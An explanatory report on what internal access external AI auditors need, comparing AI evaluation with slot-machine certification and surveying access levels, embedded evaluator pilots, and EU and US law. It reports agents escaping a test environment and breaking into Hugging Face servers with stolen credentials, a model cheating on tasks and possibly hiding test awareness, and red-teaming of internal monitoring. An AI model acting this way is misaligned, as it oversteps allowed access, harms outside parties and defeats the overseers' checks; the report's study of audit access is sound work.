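# How much internal access external AI auditors need: lessons from the certification of gambling machines, voting systems and medical devices

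## What does internal access to software or an AI model consist of?

In an AI audit, someone outside the developer's company examines an AI system or the developer's claims about it. An auditor might ask whether a chatbot gives real help with a biological weapon, whether a hiring tool scores men and women alike, or whether a company ran the safety tests it reports. Auditors who test models are often called evaluators. In most of this work, the auditor sends the model inputs, reads the outputs, and consults whatever documents the developer chooses to share. Some researchers want auditors to also have access to the numbers inside the model, the code, the training data and the company's own records. Developers are wary because these are trade secrets and because anyone who takes a copy of a model can run it.

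Regulators of slot machines, voting systems and medical devices faced the same conflict long before, because manufacturers guard the software in these products and somebody had to decide who may read it. In gambling and voting, much of the reading is done by test laboratories, which are private companies that a regulator accredits or registers to examine products against set rules. Medical-device regulators usually work without seeing the code. How far these practices apply to AI depends on what there is to inspect, which differs a good deal between a slot machine and a language model.

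### Source code, program and hash

Source code is the text that programmers write. In a slot machine, one line of it might set the top prize:

`if (a == 7 && b == 7 && c == 7) pay(500);`

A slot machine's source code might contain a line that sets the payout for three sevens at 500 credits. A processor cannot run that line directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into machine instructions. The result, called the compiled program or build, is installed in the machine. On a common PC processor, the instruction that loads the number 500 is the five bytes BF F4 01 00 00. A patient specialist can still find the 500 in those bytes, but the programmer's comments and most of the names are gone, and a real program is millions of bytes long.

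A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspector who has recorded the hash of an approved program can therefore check whether a machine on the casino floor has the same program without reading any code.

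A program's hash does not show which source code it was compiled from. The source code and the compiled program are different files with different hashes, and a new version of the compiler will often produce different bytes from the same source. An inspector who has found nothing wrong in the source code therefore still does not know whether the program in the machine was compiled from it. Voting-system certifiers address this with a trusted build, in which someone compiles the reviewed code under supervision.

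### One prompt through a language model

A language model also consists of a file and a program that runs it, but the file holds numbers called weights (or parameters), billions of them in a large model. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every user and every question until the developer trains the model further.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The program first splits this text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". The program then converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the model's layers one after another. Each layer multiplies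 the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. If a unit in a layer receives 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and 1, it produces 4. That 4 is an activation, an intermediate number specific to this prompt.

The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The probability of a token with score z is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If the only tokens were "Austin" with a score of 5, "Houston" with 3 and "the" with 2, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent at a temperature of 1, and a more even 63, 23 and 14 per cent at a temperature of 2. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. An auditor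 with access to token probabilities can see how likely "Houston" was, even when a user sees only "Austin".

Many models now work through a problem at length in writing, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers may show users only a summary of it. Even when hidden, the full chain of thought is text made of output tokens, which are distinct from the model's activations.

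Activations can reveal intermediate steps that a model's reply does not show. The article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that in the Dallas case, the researchers found a pattern standing for "Texas" before the model answered "Austin", although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento", as VentureBeat reported.

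Developers use gradients to train a model. They first measure the model's error with a loss function, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right token, so a probability of 84 per cent for "Austin" gives a loss of about 0.17. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training then shifts each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process many times. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a smaller, chosen set of examples. An auditor can use gradients without training the model, for instance to find which change to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely.

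Weights and activations also differ in how long they last. A developer can store weights on a disk, copy them and hash them like any other file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that activations exist only briefly and that developers rarely keep them. An auditor who wants activations has to run the model or have someone else run it.

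### Black, grey, white and outside the box

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and most later papers start from their version.

Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations, and the extent of that view varies. White-box access is the full ability to read and alter activations, gradients and weights, including through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reserve "white-box" for auditors who could also copy the weights. They use "de facto white-box" when the auditor can run any computation on the internals through an interface that the developer hosts, but cannot take the weights away. In their table of techniques, the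 two differ only in whether the auditor can copy the weights, so it is reasonable to call both white-box and say separately who holds the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, documentation, training settings, deployment details, and the results of internal tests. It is separate from white-box access, so an auditor may have all the weights but no documents, or many documents but no access to the model itself.

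Later papers use the same words and draw the lines elsewhere. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, both cite Casper and colleagues, and the two papers appeared in the same month. They disagree on several items. (A dash means that the definitions do not mention the item; a "helpful-only" model is a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.)

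| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | – | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Activations | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full | Grey-box to read, white-box for full access including changes | Grey-box for some, white-box for all |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
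| Helpful-only model | – | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | On a separate scale, "model information" | Outside-the-box |

The definition of white-box access can vary even within a single document. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes training data, but their table of access levels treats it as separate from white-box access. The definitions of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write for investigators after an incident, differ further. Their typical grey-box investigator is a firm that uses another company's model. It has its own logs, prompts and settings, but may never see any of the model's internal values. Their white-box access includes both the training data and the weights.

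Because of this disagreement, a developer's announcement that it gave an auditor "grey-box access" could mean that the auditor fine-tuned the model or only read its chain of thought. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, conclude that no common framework exists for describing evaluators' access. Two of the 2026 papers propose graded scales. Charnock and colleagues define access levels AL1 to AL3, while Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence an audit deserves rather than access alone. For experiments, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replace the box terms with numbered levels. Level 0 is the model's output, level 1 the logits or token probabilities, and level 2 the activations of the last hidden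 layer, with higher levels continuing back through the earlier layers to the first. This scale is precise, but it measures only how much of the model an auditor can see.

### Seeing, doing, and where it happens

Much of the confusion about internal access arises because "access" refers to three things that vary separately: what an auditor sees, what the auditor may do with it, and whose machines the auditor works on.

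Bucknall and Trager split access to a model into sampling from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them, with information about the model as a further category. They note that an auditor can modify a model's internals without inspecting them. In an ablation, for example, a researcher sets part of a model to zero and observes how its answers change, without needing to know the original values. Auditors could also use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to detect a feature, such as the presence of a lie, from a model's activations. The auditor would not need to see the activations if the developer's servers trained the probe and returned only its classifications.

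Reading and altering also support different conclusions. The "Texas" pattern that the Anthropic researchers read in the activations might have been a by-product with no effect on the answer. Swapping it for "California" showed that the answer depended on the pattern. Retraining goes further and produces a different model, whose behavior is evidence of what the original could become with a little extra training. That evidence matters a great deal if customers or thieves can do such training, and less if they cannot.

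An auditor can work on their own machines, which requires a copy of the weights; on the developer's premises, where they may be allowed to see everything but not take copies away; or remotely through a hosted interface. The location does not determine how deep the access goes, so an auditor at the developer's offices may see only documents, while a remote auditor with a good interface can change the model's activations. Location does affect how much the auditor can trust the results, because whoever runs the computation also controls which model is tested.

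Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained network) from the system that a developer builds around it with a user interface, data connections and safety filters. A query to a public chatbot tests the model and the surrounding system together. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor with only black-box access often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

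### Specified and learned behaviour

In ordinary software, white-box testing means reading the code. NIST's *White Box Testing* describes it as testing an application's internal structures rather than its functionality, and TechTarget's *white box testing* describes testers designing their tests from the source code. For AI models, Casper and colleagues instead class source code as "outside-the-box" access, because a model's behaviour comes largely from its trained weights, whereas a slot machine's comes from its code.

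A slot machine's source code specifies what the machine does. Suppose each of its three reels has 20 equally likely positions, and one of them is a seven. On average, three sevens then come up once in 8,000 games, and the line of code above returns 500/8,000, or 6.25 per cent, of each one-credit stake to the players. Each game is random, but the code fixes the odds, so an inspector can work this out before anyone plays. Inspectors can overlook mistakes and tricks in the code, but these are still written there as instructions.

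An AI developer's code instead specifies how many layers the model has, in which order to multiply the numbers, which data to train on, and how to compute the gradients. It doesn't state the capital of Texas or list the requests that the model will refuse. The same code can run a model that declines to explain nerve agents and the helpful-only version of that model, because the two differ only in their weights, which nobody can read as instructions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says of the strategies that the company's models learn in training: "They arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers." Experiments like the one with Dallas recover parts of these strategies, one prompt at a time.

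While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit, because an auditor can't learn a model's behaviour from its code, as one can with a slot machine. But it is a weak argument against internal access, because the behaviour is encoded in the model's weights, and a developer can give auditors access to those too.

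An auditor can hash a file of model weights just as a gaming inspector hashes a program, and so confirm that two files are the same model. But someone has read the source code of the approved gaming program, whereas people have only tested and partly probed the model. Other parts of an AI product are more like a slot machine's software. Programmers wrote the rules that decide which tools a model may use, whether a filter is switched on and what the logs record, so an auditor with the source code can read them.

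## What access do outside AI auditors get today, and what can the law compel?

Developers grant outside auditors access by contract, and until recently this was little more than black-box access. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that evaluators could usually query a model and sometimes read its chain of thought, but could not examine its activations, gradients or weights. Evaluators typically had days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

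Developers have since given outside evaluators considerably more access, especially in the autumn of 2026, when some evaluators began working in developers' offices. Most of what they have added is outside-the-box access and extra versions of the model. European regulators can legally demand a lot of access, but mostly as a last resort. The main US state laws require companies to publish and report information, but not to give anyone access.

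### Versions, reasoning and records

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) reports that it received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, evidently without the usual guardrails. It also received the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's coding agent, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. It does not list access to token probabilities, activations or fine-tuning.

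Even so, METR struggled to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that the model's output mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may detect tests less often, or it may detect them without writing that down, and an auditor who can read only text can't easily tell which.

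Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release, and they too have relied on agreements with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that it had given the British institute versions of its models that do not refuse requests, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The same month, Anthropic said that both institutes had tested its safeguards in several configurations, including one with no protection, and had seen the scores that its filters assigned to each exchange. This is grey-box access to the safeguards, which matters because an attacker has to get past them as well as the model.

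Company records have become a larger part of auditors' work. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar exercise in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. An auditor who tests only released products misses these internal models, which may be more capable than anything on sale.

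### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). At the time, outside testers often examined the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research has an obvious interest in the arrangement it recommends, but its point about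 timing is hard to dispute. That point supports earlier and wider access more than deeper access to the model's internals.

Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

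OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

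Apollo Research has the longest stay of the partners that have published a duration. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under "scoped rules of access", they will examine training, evaluations and internal use for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors.

| Auditor | Subject | Access described |
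|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Models that do not refuse, safeguard prototypes, monitors' chains of thought |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Versions with and without safeguards, filter scores, internal documents |
| Apollo Research and UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week of testing |
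| METR | Best internal models of four companies, early 2026 | Raw chains of thought, non-public information on capabilities, use and monitoring |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers |
| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | "Employee-like" access for six staff |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, pilot announced November 2026 | Scoped access for six staff over four months |
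| Transluce | OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts |

### Who controls scope, timing and publication

AI developers mostly decide what outside auditors can examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues write that custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, govern access to non-public information, and that developers can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it, and what they publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public summary. Anthropic can require METR's embedded team to redact certain sensitive findings.

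Transluce has published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models.

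Other terms limit the damage those restrictions can do. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce has editorial control of the report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The full text goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. This right doesn't give an auditor more access, but it lets readers take those limits into account when judging the findings. Without it, a reader who saw only "Transluce found no deception in the models it tested" would not know that results on the internal model could not appear in the report.

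The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to standardise these terms with AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that co-developed the standard, applies it by testing pre-release versions as close as possible to the ones customers will use, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

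AEF-1 ties access to the claim being tested, which seems right. An evaluator who wants to know whether a public chatbot gives dangerous advice needs the chatbot with its filters on, while one who wants to know what a thief could do with the weights needs a different kind of access. But the standard leaves what counts as "sufficient" access to judgement. Charnock and colleagues object that it does not say concretely when each method of access is necessary. It therefore does not settle disagreements between developers and evaluators about whether activations are needed.

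### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records about it, and Korbak was their technical contact.

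Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and the IT department never removed it when she asked.

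OpenAI says that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports a slightly different statement, in which OpenAI said that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that contact with evaluators was part of the complaint, though not all of it. METR declined to comment. Without the specific allegations, an outsider can't judge whether Korbak overstepped a reasonable rule or did what his job required.

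In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the work. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, and METR joined the November pilot. The fear of narrower access is harder to rule out, because the pilot gives auditors much less access than an employee has.

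The letter also warned of a chilling effect on the remaining staff. This matters for audits because much of what an auditor learns inside a company comes from employees who explain which records exist and what they mean. If employees can't tell which conversations might cost them their jobs, they will say less, whatever the contract allows. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees, so the company evidently sees a need for rules on them.

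### What the EU AI Act lets regulators demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates three powers of access, held by different authorities. Two cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The third covers general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

Article 74 covers market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale. In the 2024 text, they are entitled to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. Source code comes later and on stricter terms. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

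- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It has exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Annex VII of the EU AI Act sets out how a notified body examines a high-risk system before it reaches the market. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state authorises to assess products. It reads the technical documentation, may look at the training data, and may demand more tests or run its own. If all other reasonable means have failed, it may request access to "the training and trained models", including the relevant parameters. This gives it a legal route to the weights, and so potentially to white-box access, subject to the law on trade secrets.

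Few systems would reach that last step, because under the 2024 text most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, need only an internal check by the provider. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already require outside assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in the National Law Review. An authority may ask for source code only to check those duties, so it has little use for the power until they apply.

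For the largest models, Article 92 matters more. It lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

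Article 92 does not mention weights or activations. "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include them, especially through an interface that the developer hosts, but a provider could dispute this. The article explicitly names only source code, which reveals far less about a language model's behaviour than the weights do. Annex VII, by contrast, provides for access to the trained model. Article 92 also gives independent evaluators no right of their own, so an auditor can use it only at the Commission's invitation.

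### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta declined.

Signatories of the Code promise to give internal and external evaluation teams adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code lists activations, gradients, token scores and the model versions with the fewest safeguards as things a team may need, where appropriate. Its guideline for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of that time.

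The Code does not specify what is "appropriate" in a particular case. Charnock and colleagues explain that appropriate practice may mean current best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process, and they intend their levels AL1 to AL3 to fill this gap. A signatory may also skip outside evaluation altogether if the new model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions make sense when few organisations can do the work, but the company itself first decides whether they apply, and only the AI Office can object.

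### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws make more information about what companies do public, but neither gives outside auditors a right of access. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer may lawfully report that they took no part. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

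| Measure | Who may demand or receive information | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public; California's Office of Emergency Services | Published safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025, effective January 2027 | The public; an office in New York's financial regulator | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
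| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced September 2025 | The US Department of Energy | On request, code, training data, weights, and details of architecture and training |

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went somewhat further. It entitled the attorney general to read a company's safety protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law.

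The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine violators at least one million dollars a day. Of the three measures, only this bill would let a government demand the weights. It is also the closest of the measures described here to slot machine licensing, because the government could ask for the internals first and keep the product off the market until it had them. A single agency would then hold copies of, or have access to, several companies' most valuable files, and would have to protect them.

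A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October 2026. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" that, under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court test would make access more important, because the government would struggle to prove such a risk without having seen inside the company.

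### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements restrict some of these demands. Under Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, no member may require access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. Canada would appear to break this rule if it required American developers to file their source code before selling a model there.

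The article's second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to preserve and hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided that they protect it against unauthorised disclosure. The stepwise demands in the EU's Act, which require a reasoned request about a particular system, would fit easily within such an exception. It is less clear that a rule requiring code review of every product before sale would fit, because lawyers could dispute whether a routine examination is a "specific" one.

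The restriction protects only companies from the other member countries, so it would not stop the US government from demanding code from OpenAI or Anthropic. The agreement's digital chapter also excludes government procurement, so a public buyer can ask for the code of whatever it buys. The article covers source code and the algorithms expressed in it, but not a language model's weights. On a plain reading, a regulator in any of the three countries could make access to the weights a condition of sale, even where it could not do the same for the program that runs them.

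## How do gambling regulators obtain and verify the code of a slot machine?

Before a Nevada casino may offer a new slot machine, a private test laboratory normally has to read the machine's source code and certify it. European regulators, by contrast, can usually demand an AI system's source code only after other checks have failed.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board examines the machines, and its Chair approves most of them. The Nevada Gaming Commission adopts the regulations and decides cases the Board refers to it. The main rules are in the Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), last revised in August, and the Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026).

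Many of these rules concern the "control program", meaning any software that affects whether a player wins or loses. It includes the random number generator and the code that turns random numbers into symbols, pays prizes, keeps the accounts and checks the other software. Graphics and sound don't count unless players need them to understand the game. A manufacturer therefore needs approval to change how often a symbol appears, but not to redraw it.

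### From the manufacturer to the casino floor

A company that wants to sell the three-reel game from the earlier example first needs a manufacturer's licence, which it applies for by the same procedure as a large casino. If the company uses an outside programmer, the Commission may also examine that person's suitability. If it finds the programmer unsuitable, no new machine containing their code can be approved.

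The company next sends the game to a registered test laboratory. Once the laboratory has certified it, the company applies to the Board. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) ask for:

- a deposit of at least $13,000, against which the Board charges $200 an hour;
- a report that goes through the rules one by one and explains how the machine complies with each;
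- a description of the machine and of every control program, in both technical and plain language, signed under penalty of perjury;
- wiring diagrams, screen images and the mathematics behind every table of prizes;
- the number of the laboratory's certification.

The Board's staff check that the submission is complete and that the laboratory certified the game properly. The Chair may also require up to two working machines, which the Board's engineers can dismantle.

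The Chair can then allow or order a field test in a casino for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90. The manufacturer may not change the machine during the test without permission, and neither its staff nor the casino's may play it. A new machine can skip this stage if another jurisdiction with materially the same standards has approved it and at least ten have been in use there for 30 days. A faster route, called New Innovation Beta, allows a field test to begin before the laboratory has certified the machine. The casino must then tell players that the machine is unfinished, and the laboratory must still certify it before final approval.

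After evaluating a machine, the Board sends the manufacturer a report that explains how the machine works but takes no view on whether to approve it. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct the explanation or leave it as it is, and must certify under penalty of perjury that the final version is correct to the best of its knowledge. The Chair can revoke the approval if the machine turns out to work differently from the certified explanation. An AI auditor could do the same, for example by describing how a developer's internal monitoring works and asking the developer to sign the description.

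### Who holds the source code

Until this year, both the laboratory and the Nevada Gaming Control Board received the code. The 2023 version of the Nevada Gaming Commission's regulation required manufacturers to give the Board all executable software and the source code of every program with no evident use outside a gaming machine. The Board's *New Gaming Device Approval Request Form* (2025) still had "Copies of all source code" on its checklist in October 2025.

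In March 2026, the Nevada Gaming Control Board told manufacturers that "software images and source code are no longer required" (*Updated Submission Standards and Forms*, 2026). Under 2024 guidelines summarised by JD Supra, the Board was already supposed to rely on testing laboratories' certifications "to the fullest extent possible".

The Board can still obtain the code, because it may request any further programming or equipment it needs to evaluate a machine and has a right to enter the laboratories. But its engineers no longer receive the code routinely, so they are less likely to notice something that a laboratory missed. One benefit is that one fewer organisation now stores every manufacturer's secrets. The notice gives no reason for the change.

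To test a gaming device against its standard GLI-11, the laboratory Gaming Laboratories International (GLI, 2016) requires the manufacturer to submit the complete source code with useful comments, and a history showing who changed each module, when and why. The manufacturer must also supply the compiler and any other tools GLI needs to build the program, two sets of the finished software, and the calculations behind the payback percentage. If the manufacturer later changes the main software, it must send the complete source code again, because GLI can't verify the new version from the altered parts alone.

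### Checking the payback percentage

Nevada requires every machine to have a theoretical return of at least 75 per cent of the money staked on each wager it offers. For a simple game, an inspector can check this with arithmetic.

Suppose each 20-position reel in the example game has one seven, three bells, six cherries and ten blanks. Of the 8,000 ways the reels can stop, 27 (3 × 3 × 3) show three bells and 216 (6 × 6 × 6) show three cherries.

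| Result | Ways out of 8,000 | Prize for one credit | Share of stakes returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 500 | 6.25% |
| Three bells | 27 | 80 | 27% |
| Three cherries | 216 | 20 | 54% |
| Anything else | 7,756 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **8,000** | | **87.25%** |

The game is legal at 87.25 per cent. If the company changed one number in the code, cutting the prize for three bells from 80 credits to 40, the total would drop to 73.75 per cent and the game would be illegal.

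A tester without access to the code or the calculations would have to estimate the payback by playing, which is much slower. Most of the money comes back in a few large prizes, so results vary widely between sessions. The tester would need about 2.4 million games to get within one percentage point of the true figure with 95 per cent confidence. At five seconds a game, that would take roughly 140 days for one machine.

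But the calculation is reliable only if it matches the program. The manufacturer's figures might describe three fair reels while the code skips the seven every second time. The reviewer therefore has to confirm that the program uses the reels and prizes in the calculation, and that nothing else in the code alters the result.

Games of skill are harder to verify because their payback also depends on how well people play, which the code doesn't show. The Nevada Gaming Control Board therefore adds monitoring. The machine compares its actual payback with the theoretical one every 10,000 games, and stops if the gap exceeds 4 per cent three times in a row. So even gambling regulators monitor a product in use when its code doesn't determine how it will behave.

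### Testing the random numbers

The 87.25 per cent also depends on every reel position being equally likely. Nevada requires the random selection to meet 95 per cent confidence limits on a chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts differ from expected counts. For each symbol, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, then divides the square by the expected count. The chi-squared value is the sum of the results.

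Here are 2,000 spins of two reels. Both are supposed to have the 20 positions described above.

| Symbol | Expected | Reel A | Contribution | Reel B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 100 | 112 | 1.44 | 70 | 9.00 |
| Bell | 300 | 285 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.00 |
| Cherry | 600 | 588 | 0.24 | 600 | 0.00 |
| Blank | 1,000 | 1,015 | 0.23 | 1,030 | 0.90 |
| **Chi-squared** | | | **2.66** | | **9.90** |

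A fair reel with four symbols gives a value above 7.81 about one time in 20. Reel A passes, but Reel B fails because it shows far too few sevens.

A fair reel has a 1 in 20 chance of failing such a test, so a single failure is weak evidence that a reel is unfair. Under Nevada's rule for hardware generators, which take their randomness from a physical process, the machine keeps testing its latest 10,000 outcomes and stops only after two failures in a row. If the two samples don't overlap, a fair generator would fail both about once in 400 tries.

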